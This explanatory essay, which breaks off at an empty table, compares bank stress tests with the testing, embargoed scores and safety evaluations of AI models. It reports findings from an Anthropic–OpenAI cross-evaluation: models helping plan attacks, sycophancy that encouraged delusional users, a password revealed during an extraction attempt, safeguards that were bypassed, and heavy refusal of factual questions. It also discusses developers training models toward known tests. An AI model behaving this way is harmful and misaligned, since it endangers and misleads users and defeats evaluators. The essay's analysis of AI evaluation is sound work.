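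For the new test, supervisors gave the 19 largest bank holding companies the same two scenarios for the economy, one expected and one worse. In the worse scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009 and house prices fell by another 22%. Each bank estimated its losses using ranges that supervisors supplied for each type of loan, but it could depart from those ranges if it had evidence that its loans were different. Supervisors then replaced the banks' estimates with their own. *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) suggests that having every bank's figures at once may have helped supervisors challenge implausible ones.

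The supervisors gave banks their results privately on 24 April and asked them to keep quiet until a public release planned for 4 May, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Should bank stress test results be public* (Hennessey, 2009). The release came on 7 May, after the stock market closed.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the worse scenario. They would lose 9.1% of their loans, more than American banks had lost in any two years since 1920, including the Depression. Ten of the banks would have needed another $185 billion of capital, measured from the end of 2008. Asset sales, changes to their existing capital and better earnings had already covered $110 billion, leaving about $75 billion, of which Bank of America accounted for $34 billion.

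The ten banks had a month to write a plan to raise capital and until November to carry it out. If they couldn't raise the money privately, the Treasury would invest in them. By November they had added more than $77 billion of common equity, the type of capital they lacked, according to the Dallas Fed (2009).

### What investors learned

Peristiani and colleagues measured how the banks' shares moved around four events in 2009. They estimated how each bank's shares had moved with financial shares in general before the crisis, and counted any departure from that pattern as a reaction to the event. The table gives the average reaction over three trading days, weighted toward larger banks. It leaves out GMAC, a lender with no traded shares.

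| Event | Nine banks later found short of capital | Nine other tested banks |
|---|---|---|
| Test announced, 10 February | +1.2% | −0.4% |
| Public backing explained, 23–25 February | +16.8% | −0.1% |
| Methods published, 24 April | +2.4% | +0.5% |
| Results published, 7 May | +10.1% | −2.2% |

The largest reaction came over three days in February, more than two months before the results. During those days, the Treasury published its investment terms, and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve's chairman, told Congress he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Only the shares of banks that later proved short of capital jumped, so investors had already worked out which banks those were. The cost of insuring those banks' bonds also fell relative to the others'. Since the investment terms mattered mainly to shareholders, Peristiani and colleagues infer that investors were partly reacting to the news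 about nationalisation.

The results showed a total shortfall of $75 billion, which was good news because forecasters had expected $100 billion to $200 billion. The shares of banks with a shortfall rose again when the results came out. After adjusting for what investors had expected of each bank, Peristiani and colleagues found that the shares of banks with larger shortfalls did worse. They conclude that investors already knew which banks had shortfalls and learned from the results how large they were.

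The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. It rests on 18 banks and uses each bank's share movement in February to measure the gap that investors expected. Without that adjustment, the size of the gap explains almost nothing. The three economists also worked for the New York Fed, part of the institution that led the test, though *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) later reported the same finding in an academic journal.

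Heitz and Wheeler note that research on later tests has produced mixed results. They study medium-sized American banks that reported their own results on different days, which makes it easier to separate news about one bank from news about all of them than when every bank reports at once. *Stress testing programs and credit risk opacity of banks* finds that rating agencies disagreed about banks less often after American results came out.

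### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

Europe's first stress test with published results for each bank covered 91 banks in July 2010. Seven fell short, by a total of €3.5 billion, according to *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010), by the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS). CEBS coordinated the test, and national supervisors were responsible for conducting it. Large banks mostly used their own models, while simpler banks used figures from the European Central Bank.

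The scenario was mild. The euro area's economy shrank by 0.2% in the first year and 0.6% in the second, although the EU's economy had actually shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. Estimated losses came to about 2% of the banks' total assets, compared with about 6% in the American test. (Differences in accounting and in the assets themselves make this a rough comparison.)

The test also left out the risk that a European government might fail to repay its debts, the danger that worried investors most in 2010. Banks had to mark down Greek government bonds by 23% and Irish ones by 13%, but only those they held for trading, not those they planned to keep. CEBS did not test whether banks could keep borrowing.

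Ireland's two largest banks, Allied Irish Banks (AIB) and Bank of Ireland, both passed the 2010 European stress tests. RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests* reported that AIB's pass assumed it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. Instead, the Irish banking industry collapsed that year. In the 2011 test, the three Irish banks included ended the adverse scenario with a combined capital ratio of 9.8%, which would have been −0.1% without the capital added early that year.

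That second test used a stricter measure of capital, a bigger economic shock and some provision for losses on government bonds that banks meant to keep. Announcing it early did some good, because banks could count any capital they raised by the end of April. Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 of the 90 banks would have failed, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. By the cut-off, banks had raised about €50 billion, and only eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion, according to the European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011).

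The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia easily cleared the 5% pass mark. Its capital ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the adverse scenario, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*. Three months later, Dexia could no longer borrow in the markets and customers were withdrawing deposits. On 20 October, the Belgian state bought Dexia's Belgian bank for €4 billion, and the group put most of its other businesses up for sale. Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of what remained, as Dexia (2011) announced.

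The European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is partly fair, since no test can allow for everything that happens afterwards, and the European Banking Authority had warned in its report that banks might have trouble borrowing. But Dexia's weakness wasn't new. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 July 2012 on measure SA.34440* (2012) describes its funding as particularly vulnerable and says the market was well aware of this. The test measured whether Dexia had enough capital to absorb losses on its assets, so the bank got a good result despite its well-known funding problem.

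### Why the American test worked better

The scenario is only part of the explanation. American supervisors could risk finding a large shortfall because the Treasury had already promised to cover it. In Europe, each government backed its own banks, and some governments were in financial trouble themselves. A supervisor who finds a shortfall that nobody can cover may start a panic, and so has a strong reason to choose a test that finds a small one. The European Banking Authority wrote that its 2011 scenario was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. A public body would have found it awkward to test banks against a default that its own governments had promised to prevent.

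European supervisors did come to publish more detail about their tests. Insurance Journal's *Stress Test Puts Banks' Euro Zone Debt in Spotlight* (2011) reported that critics called the 2011 test too soft, but that its more than 900 pages of data let analysts run a harsher one. A realistic markdown of the weaker governments' bonds would have added at least €40 billion to the capital banks needed, 16 times the official shortfall. On the next trading day, European bank shares fell to their lowest level in two years. Investors could correct the official result because they had the figures behind it, which readers of an AI system card that gives only a conclusion don't have.

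An outside examiner of AI models would have no money to offer a developer that fails. The nearest equivalent would be a set period to repair the model's safeguards and retake the test, much as the American banks had six months to carry out their plans. Without something like this, a developer that failed could fall behind its competitors, and the examiner would face heavy pressure to let everyone pass.

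### When publishing results does harm

A bank can fail simply because lenders lose confidence in it, so publishing the truth about a weak bank may cause it to fail. Suppose ten banks must each repay 100 this week, and each can borrow as much as lenders think its assets are worth. Eight banks have assets worth 110 and two have assets worth 80. Lenders can't tell them apart, so they lend any bank the average, 104, and all ten survive. If an examiner publishes each bank's figure, the two weak banks can borrow only 80 and fail.

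In a worse year, only four banks have assets worth 110 and six have assets worth 80. The average is 92, so no bank can borrow enough and all ten fail. Publishing every figure would save the four strong banks. The examiner could save two more by passing two weak banks along with the four strong ones and announcing only that these six passed. Their average is exactly 100, so all six can borrow enough.

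Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner have analysed this trade-off formally. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed*, Goldstein and Sapra (2014) also put the loss of such risk-sharing first among the problems with publication, though they favour publication overall because it promotes financial stability.

The example shows that a lenient test can be a sensible policy but is fragile. If the two weak banks' assets lose any more value, the average drops below 100 and the four strong banks fail with them. Public money removes the dilemma, because an examiner who can give 20 to each of the six weak banks can publish everything, and all ten survive at a cost of 120.

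Most of this argument for secrecy doesn't apply to AI. A developer may lose customers after a bad result, but losing people's trust doesn't make its model more dangerous. The case for withholding some details, such as instructions for defeating a model's safeguards, is stronger.

Publication may also make companies less candid with the examiner. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) analyses this problem for banks and finds that supervisors who publish must spend more on monitoring, and that the capital they demand matches each bank's risks less closely. Publication is still better if the supervisors' own model is relatively inaccurate. AI evaluators are far from agreeing on how to measure most risks, which also suggests that they should publish.

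### Preparing for the test alone

If banks know exactly how supervisors will calculate their losses, they can improve their results without becoming safer. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 10% in a real recession, but the supervisors' model projects losses of 10% on the first and 4% on the second. A bank that moves $10 billion from the first kind to the second cuts its estimated loss on that money from $1 billion to $400 million, but it would still lose $1 billion in a real recession.

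A common stress test gives every bank the same reason to buy loans whose risk the model underestimates, so when a recession comes, they all lose money on the same loans. Separate examiners using different models would at least have made different mistakes.

Goldstein and Sapra therefore recommend that the Federal Reserve keep its models secret so that banks don't "study to the test", as Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests* explains. They also recommend that it publish each bank's exposures by asset type, country and maturity, so that investors can judge whether a bank has gamed the result. The Federal Reserve has since proposed to publish its models and take public comments on them and on its scenarios. Banks and outside experts could then find errors in the models, but banks would also learn which risks the models miss.

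Keeping results secret is harder to defend. In 2020, the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a test of the effects of Covid-19. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti replied in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure is the main point of such a test.

AI developers can prepare for a known test even more easily than banks, by training a model on similar questions. An examiner that publishes results for several companies' models on one day, such as a government institute or a proposed self-regulatory body, would need to keep some questions secret and change them each time. A common date would make the results easy to compare, but it would also make a weak test more persuasive. If a developer says its model is safe, readers can allow for its interest in saying so. They are less likely to doubt an official table in which every model has passed,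 even if the examiner never tested for the most important danger.

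## AI test results held for a common date

In July 2025, the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, asked several AI companies to hold back their models' scores. Unlike bank supervisors, who could choose one day for publishing results, the organisers had no legal power over the companies. OpenAI announced first, on 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed two days later. Harmonic, a smaller company, waited until 28 July, the date it said the organisers had requested.

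### The Olympiad of July 2025

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) face six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. They write full proofs, which coordinators mark out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the problems, enough for a silver medal. A former member of the team recalled in Jiang's forum thread *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025) that the team had promised to share nothing until the contest was over. For the 2025 contest, in Australia, the organisers invited AI companies to a side event for the first time. The companies also tested unreleased models privately on that year's problems.

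On 28 June, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote in Jiang's *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (2025), another forum thread, that he was nervous about "possible chaos". Nobody knew which companies would enter, or which would keep quiet about a poor result. Joseph Myers, who later attended the contest, added that a company in a hurry might announce its results while many of the people able to comment were busy at the contest or travelling home.

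OpenAI did much as Myers had feared. On the evening of the closing ceremony, one of its researchers announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, the minimum for gold. The next day, Harmonic posted that the IMO Board had asked it and the other participating companies to wait until 28 July (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*). Google DeepMind had planned to announce its result on that date but did so on 21 July instead. Its model had solved the same five problems and also earned 35 points.

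People involved gave different accounts of how long the organisers wanted companies to wait. Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* includes the statements by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's Noam Brown.

| Source of the account | When companies could announce |
|---|---|
| Harmonic | 28 July |
| Hassabis, on the IMO Board's original request | After experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim |
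| Brown, on what an organiser told OpenAI | After the closing ceremony |
| Myers, on the coordinators' general view | At least a week after the closing ceremony |

All four could be honest, because OpenAI was not among the companies whose models the organisers had agreed to test. Brown said the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier, but only about a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI declined because its model wrote proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it a version that allowed them. Before announcing, he spoke to one organiser, who he said asked only that OpenAI wait for the ceremony to end. Hassabis said Google had permission to announce when it did. It isn't clear whether the organisers also let Harmonic announce before the later date.

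A coordinator whom Edwards quotes secondhand disputed Brown's account and said OpenAI had announced before the ceremony. This is probably wrong. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post by one of the graders, is very critical of the companies, but it puts the first announcement within an hour after the students received their medals. Myers complained that OpenAI had announced before the closing party, and the coordinator may also have meant the party.

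The organisers could do little except complain. Another coordinator wrote in *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* that there were no formal agreements or rules on AI participation. Myers reported, with the permission of the IMO's secretary general, that the jury and coordinators generally considered announcements so close to the contest "rude and inappropriate". OpenAI had apparently never negotiated a date with its rivals, unlike the two Utah groups that discussed one in 1989. It could test its model without the organisers' help, and it used marks from its own panel in place of official ones.

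One early announcement made waiting less attractive for everyone else. According to *IMO 2025*, employees of another AI company came to the dinner after the ceremony with laptops and asked graders to mark their model's answers on the spot. Google announced a week earlier than it had planned. Harmonic kept to 28 July, when it published its results and Lean proofs, as Meiburg (2025) noted in *Harmonic*. But once two much larger companies had claimed gold, Harmonic had little to gain by announcing a few days sooner. If all three had announced on 28 July, readers would have learned at once that three companies had solved the same five problems. Instead, OpenAI's result was the only one of the three announced for two days.

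### What the gold medals left unchecked

The organisers mainly wanted to protect the students' moment of recognition. A nine-day embargo would also have left time to examine the claims, though perhaps not their most important parts.

Three former IMO medallists chosen by OpenAI graded its answers and had to agree on every mark. Google described its own result as officially graded, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. Two of the graders nevertheless warned readers about claims of official marking. Coordinators normally use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and consult one another so that similar answers get similar marks, and they can't do any of this when reading a proof on someone's laptop at a party. Neither grader said whose laptops they meant, so the complaint doesn't show that Google's marks were unsound, and Dolinar's confirmation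 supports those marks.

The scores are probably right, because both companies published their proofs and anyone with the training could check them. A commenter on *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* who went through the answers to three problems thought both companies would most likely have earned full marks on them.

Outsiders could not check how the models had produced the proofs. Dolinar said the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power a company used, whether people had helped and whether the results could be reproduced. Google said it had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons between models, or between models and students, when each team chooses its own test conditions.

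The number of attempts is one such condition that can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of ten. If it makes 32 attempts and someone reliably picks out a correct one, its chance of solving the problem rises from 10% to 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Myers had argued before the contest that the AI itself must choose which answer to submit. Even under that rule, a model that makes many attempts and judges them well has an advantage that no student has. The mathematician Emily Riehl made this point in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, comparing the practice to several students working separately and then submitting only the best solution.

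Riehl preferred proofs in a language such as Lean, because a program checks every step and nobody has to trust a panel of graders. Harmonic's proofs were of this kind, but a correct Lean proof doesn't show how hard the task was. Some IMO problems ask contestants to find an answer and then prove it. After watching Harmonic's presentation, Myers asked whether the company had included the answers in the problem statements it gave its model, which would have left the model with less to do than the students.

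Interpreting the gold medals also took time. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) appeared on 7 August, 19 days after OpenAI's announcement. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a rating Chen had given to only two other IMO problems since 2000. Google had already reported in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest. Epoch AI concluded that the medals showed better reliability, since each model had only one submission per problem, but were weak evidence of new abilities. Readers of the news on 19 July would have got a more dramatic impression. Waiting until 28 July would not have been long enough for this analysis, though others might have prepared theirs sooner if they had known the date.

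An embargo also doesn't require companies to announce their results. The IMO publishes every student's marks, and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) list the British team's marks for each problem, including zeros. A company whose model does badly, however, can keep the result private. To prevent this, organisers would have to register entrants before the test and publish every score afterwards, but a company that disliked those terms could still test its model on its own.

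### Perfect scores in July 2026

A year later, students sat the papers in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and the contest ended on 20 July, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *team usa takes second place at 67th imo* (2026). By 22 July, two Chinese companies had claimed perfect scores, Huawei with a system called Celia and Xiaohongshu, a social media company known in English as RedNote, with its own model. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credited RedNote with the first perfect score by an AI model. Only seven of the 666 students got perfect scores.

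It is unclear what waiting rule, if any, applied in 2026. The one-week wait that coordinators wanted in 2025 would have ruled out announcements before 27 July. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (AFP in The Straits Times, 2026) mentions no such date and describes the two companies as the first to announce, adding that others might follow. Both companies did wait for the contest to end.

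The test conditions seem to have been stricter than in 2025. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the contest committee had organised the marking. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026), the company also said that nobody could give the model hints, edit its answers or choose between several solutions. These rules would meet most of Myers's objections. But the newspaper noted that the companies had not published enough detail for outsiders to compare the models' computing power or number of attempts.

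Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) treats both scores as officially graded. The evidence for this comes mainly from the companies, and AFP's report includes no confirmation from the IMO. Xiaohongshu's claim is probably true, because it is specific and the organisers could easily have denied it, but the company is reporting on its own model.

An embargo on entrants would not have kept AI scores out of the news, because once the problems are public, anyone with access to a good model can produce a score and post it. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four had scored 42. Jurnalul reported that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude had done the marking. Their marks are much weaker evidence than marks from human coordinators, especially as one of the four models came from Anthropic.

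### How chip makers keep to a shared date

MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models, has kept competitors to common dates since 2018. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, runs the tests, and entrants include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google. One long-running test measured how long each entrant took to train the same image-recognition model to label 75.9% of a set of test images correctly.

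MLCommons usually holds two rounds of tests a year for training models and two for running them. All entrants submit their results by the same deadline, with the code and logs behind them. They then have a few weeks to examine one another's submissions and object to anything that breaks the rules. A committee settles disputes, and entrants correct or withdraw faulty results. Entrants must keep the results confidential until MLCommons publishes them all on a set day.

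Competitors make good reviewers because they understand the technology and want to find faults in a rival's entry. They also have the code, so they can check much of the entry themselves. The penalties are modest, but they matter to a company that wants to advertise its score. MLCommons can reject a result that breaks the rules. A company may enter a system that isn't yet on sale, but MLCommons can mark the result invalid if the system doesn't become available in time. MLCommons also owns the MLPerf name, so it can demand a correction from a company that misuses a result. A company that quotes a score from outside the review process has to label it as unverified.

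Several things make it easy for entrants to wait. Customers who spend millions on computers compare products over months, so publishing a few weeks early wins few sales. A company that leaked results would also face the same competitors and reviewers in the next round. And since entrants see each other's results during the review, if one broke the embargo to publicise a good score, its rivals might publicise its bad ones.

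MLPerf also restricts its entrants less than an AI release calendar would. Nvidia and its rivals still launch chips when they like and quote their own speed figures at launch. They hold back only the MLPerf results, so they still race to announce, and buyers get a fair comparison later. Entrants choose which tests to enter. A company can run the tests privately first and stay out if it expects to lose, so MLPerf has the same problem with missing results as the IMO.

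AI developers would find it hard to copy MLPerf's peer review. A chip maker can show rivals the code for a standard model without revealing its chip design, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Google inspect an unreleased model. The reviewing that MLPerf's entrants do for one another would have to be done by an outside examiner whom all the developers trusted with access to their models.

### A contest where entrants can't mark themselves

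OpenAI could announce its IMO score early because three former medallists could tell it the score. Entrants in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, can't find out their scores this way. CASP has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers ask for proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out, or are about to work out, but have not yet made public. Entrants receive only each protein's sequence of building blocks and must submit a predicted shape by a deadline.

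Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratories' structures, without knowing which group made which prediction. A common measure runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. The assessors present their findings at a year-end meeting. Entrants have no score to announce before the structures are available.

On 30 November 2020, the first day of that year's CASP meeting, the organisers and DeepMind both announced that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had reached a median score of 92.4, far ahead of the other entrants. Much of the evidence for this surprising result became public at the same time. The result was so good that the assessors wanted to rule out cheating. One of them, Andrei Lupas, had DeepMind predict the structure of a protein that his own laboratory had failed to solve for about a decade. The prediction let his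 group make sense of its old X-ray data, which it could hardly have done if AlphaFold had only been copying known structures.

CASP's design works because the laboratories are willing to keep their structures secret for a while, and the assessors don't compete with the entrants. AI evaluators could also keep both the questions and the answers private, but many questions about safety have no answer that a laboratory can measure. CASP is held every two years, and many AI models have a shorter commercial life than that. It is also voluntary, and DeepMind did not enter in 2022 after winning in 2018 and 2020.

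### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on launch day

A developer can choose its own release date and still have an independent test score published that day. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3 the same day. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles that people can solve, all of which come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error.

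Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, the software that shows the model each puzzle and carries out its moves. ARC Prize tests every developer's models on this set-up and uses the scores to compare them. On a second set-up, which used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task, Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI said that the model "saturates" the test. The higher score is legitimate, since customers may use those tools too, but it measures the model and the tools together. Readers who saw only that score could easily have given the model all the credit. In July 2025, by contrast, two companies reported equal scores, and readers had no way to compare the conditions behind them.

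ARC Prize published on launch day, so it must have had access to Astra beforehand. A program can score the puzzles without a panel of experts, and no other developer had to agree to a date. OpenAI could not have produced an equivalent score itself, because ARC Prize controls the questions. But OpenAI decided when to grant access, and it had good reason to cooperate because it expected to do well on the test. As described earlier, SecureBio got only four working days with the same model.

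## Common deadlines for AI safety documents

A high test score attracts customers, so companies compete to publish theirs first. Safety documents attract few customers, and they tend to come late or never. In 2025, for example, Google was late to publish its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A common date for such documents is therefore mostly a deadline, whereas the Olympiad's organisers had tried to set the earliest publication date. AI companies have agreed to shared dates for safety work at least three times since 2024. Only one of these agreements has so far led to public test results from outside the company concerned.

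### Sixteen promises in Seoul

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would test its models for severe risks and what it would do about them, and to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it was not to develop or release the model.

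There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reports that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, in Britain, to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British government's institute the access they had promised.

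The Seoul deadline was more effective. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the companies that had published a framework by December 2025 and records which of nine elements each framework contains, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting development and a schedule for testing. The last column below adds up METR's entries for the original 16 signatories.

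| Company | First published | Elements present, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 9 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 9 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024, just before the Seoul summit | 9 |
| Naver | Summer 2024 | 5 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | 9 |
| G42 | February 2025 | 9 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | 8 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | 4 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 6 |
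| IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | Not on METR's list | – |

Ten of the 16 met the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Three of the ten had published before the commitments existed, so the deadline can take credit for seven frameworks at most. Six of those seven came out in the last couple of weeks, which is good evidence that the date mattered, although some companies may have held back a finished document to announce it around the summit. The other six signatories were still missing from METR's list ten months later. (Four more companies joined after Seoul. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, are on the list, which brings it to twelve.)

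The last-minute frameworks were not obviously worse than the early ones. Those from Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, contain all nine elements. Naver, a South Korean internet company, published its framework months before the deadline, and it contains five. The comparison is rough because METR assessed the versions in force in December 2025, and some companies had revised theirs by then.

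METR's tally also shows that the deadline left much of the frameworks' content open. Only eight of the twelve frameworks give conditions for halting development, although a promise not to develop models with intolerable risks was central to the Seoul commitments. Only seven say the company will try to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it. A company could evidently meet the deadline without focusing on the catastrophic risks that most of the frameworks address. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, deals mainly with harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

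METR is also a sympathetic reviewer, since it introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. It recorded whether each document contained an element, which is a much easier test than whether the company does what the document says. A framework describes how a company intends to test its models and contains no results, so even 16 perfect frameworks would not have shown whether a particular model was safe. Some of the documents produced for the Seoul deadline were still useful, because outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold.

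xAI shows what a company lost by being late. Its February draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that date in May, released Grok 4 in July without a system card, and published the final framework in August. Critics complained, but the commitments contained no penalty, and nothing prevented xAI from releasing its model in the meantime.

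Companies can also change their frameworks after publishing them. All twelve provide for updates, and Anthropic used one in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

Legislators have since given the idea more force. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, though for the largest developers that is trivial compared with the value of an early release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

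### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in June and early July. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of the usual filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

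Much of Anthropic's testing was automated. One Claude model simulated users in invented situations, and another scored the conversations, usually without being told which company's model it was scoring. The misuse scores are based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones.

Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", but every model showed some behaviour that worried them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when their instructions encouraged it. A simple direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the most extreme cases, models from both companies came to encourage simulated users who appeared delusional.

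The report is less clear about o4-mini. Its opening summary says that o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as Anthropic's own models, but a later passage groups o4-mini with the two GPT models as worse in many respects, including misuse. The summary alone therefore gives too favorable an impression of o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed their operator's instructions well when a user tried to override them. Their safeguards were easier to bypass than those of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, though errors in automatic grading explained part of the gap in one test. In one example, Opus 4 identified a user's attempt to extract a password but revealed the password anyway. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers.

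Both companies rightly warned against exact comparisons. For one test, OpenAI replayed prompts developed to defeat its own models, which gave the Claude models an advantage. Anthropic built some of its scenarios around Claude's known faults, which could have favoured OpenAI's models. But Anthropic also ran many tests with software designed for Claude, which almost certainly caused the clear tool-use errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of conversations. These biases don't all favour the same company's models, and readers can't simply subtract them from the results.

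Unlike the Seoul frameworks, the results are still evidence that someone outside the developer has checked. The checker was a rival with good reason to look for faults, much like the chip makers who review one another's MLPerf results. The check was partial because Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models and left out the stronger o3-pro, which didn't work with Anthropic's tools.

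Publishing on the same day protected each company from a one-sided story. If Anthropic had published alone, the news would have been that OpenAI's models help people plan attacks, and OpenAI would have had good reason to retaliate by releasing its findings about Claude. The companies also exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. If one company had delayed its report, its own faults would probably have become public while its rival's stayed private, so both had a reason to publish on time. This kind of arrangement could lead each side to go easy on the other, but both reports contain enough embarrassing material to suggest that this didn't happen on any large scale.

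The shared date did not affect the race to release models. All six models were already on sale when the tests began, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 during the roughly seven weeks between the end of Anthropic's testing and publication. OpenAI wrote in its report that GPT-5 showed substantial improvements in areas such as sycophancy and resistance to misuse. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5, so this was another unchecked claim, published alongside checked ones.

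The two companies published their reports despite a dispute. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier that month, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new models. Two rivals can evidently keep to a publication date when each holds information about the other and neither has a product launch that depends on it.

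Neither company presented the exercise as the start of a regular schedule. OpenAI thought that standard testing software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing because it requires a lot of organising and expertise in unfamiliar models. It preferred to release its testing tools openly for others to use at any time. Open release would probably lead to more testing, but it would lose the protection of simultaneous publication, since anyone who found a fault could announce it immediately.

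### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The agreement is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that it has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding".

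The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main provisions. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. An internal team should make sure the monitoring works. The company should bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

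Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord's commitments hardly go beyond existing ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already said they would let outside evaluators work inside the company. The accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore hire a different firm to answer a different question, and the answers may not be comparable even if they arrive on the same day. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually help.

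The signed text ran to 308 words and contained no deadlines, as AI Central's critical opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* pointed out. The dates came after officials met the companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes most of these dates from the White House's statement. The "roadmap and timeline" wording comes from a longer quotation in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

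| Date | What the companies agreed to do | What would be enough to meet the date |
|---|---|---|
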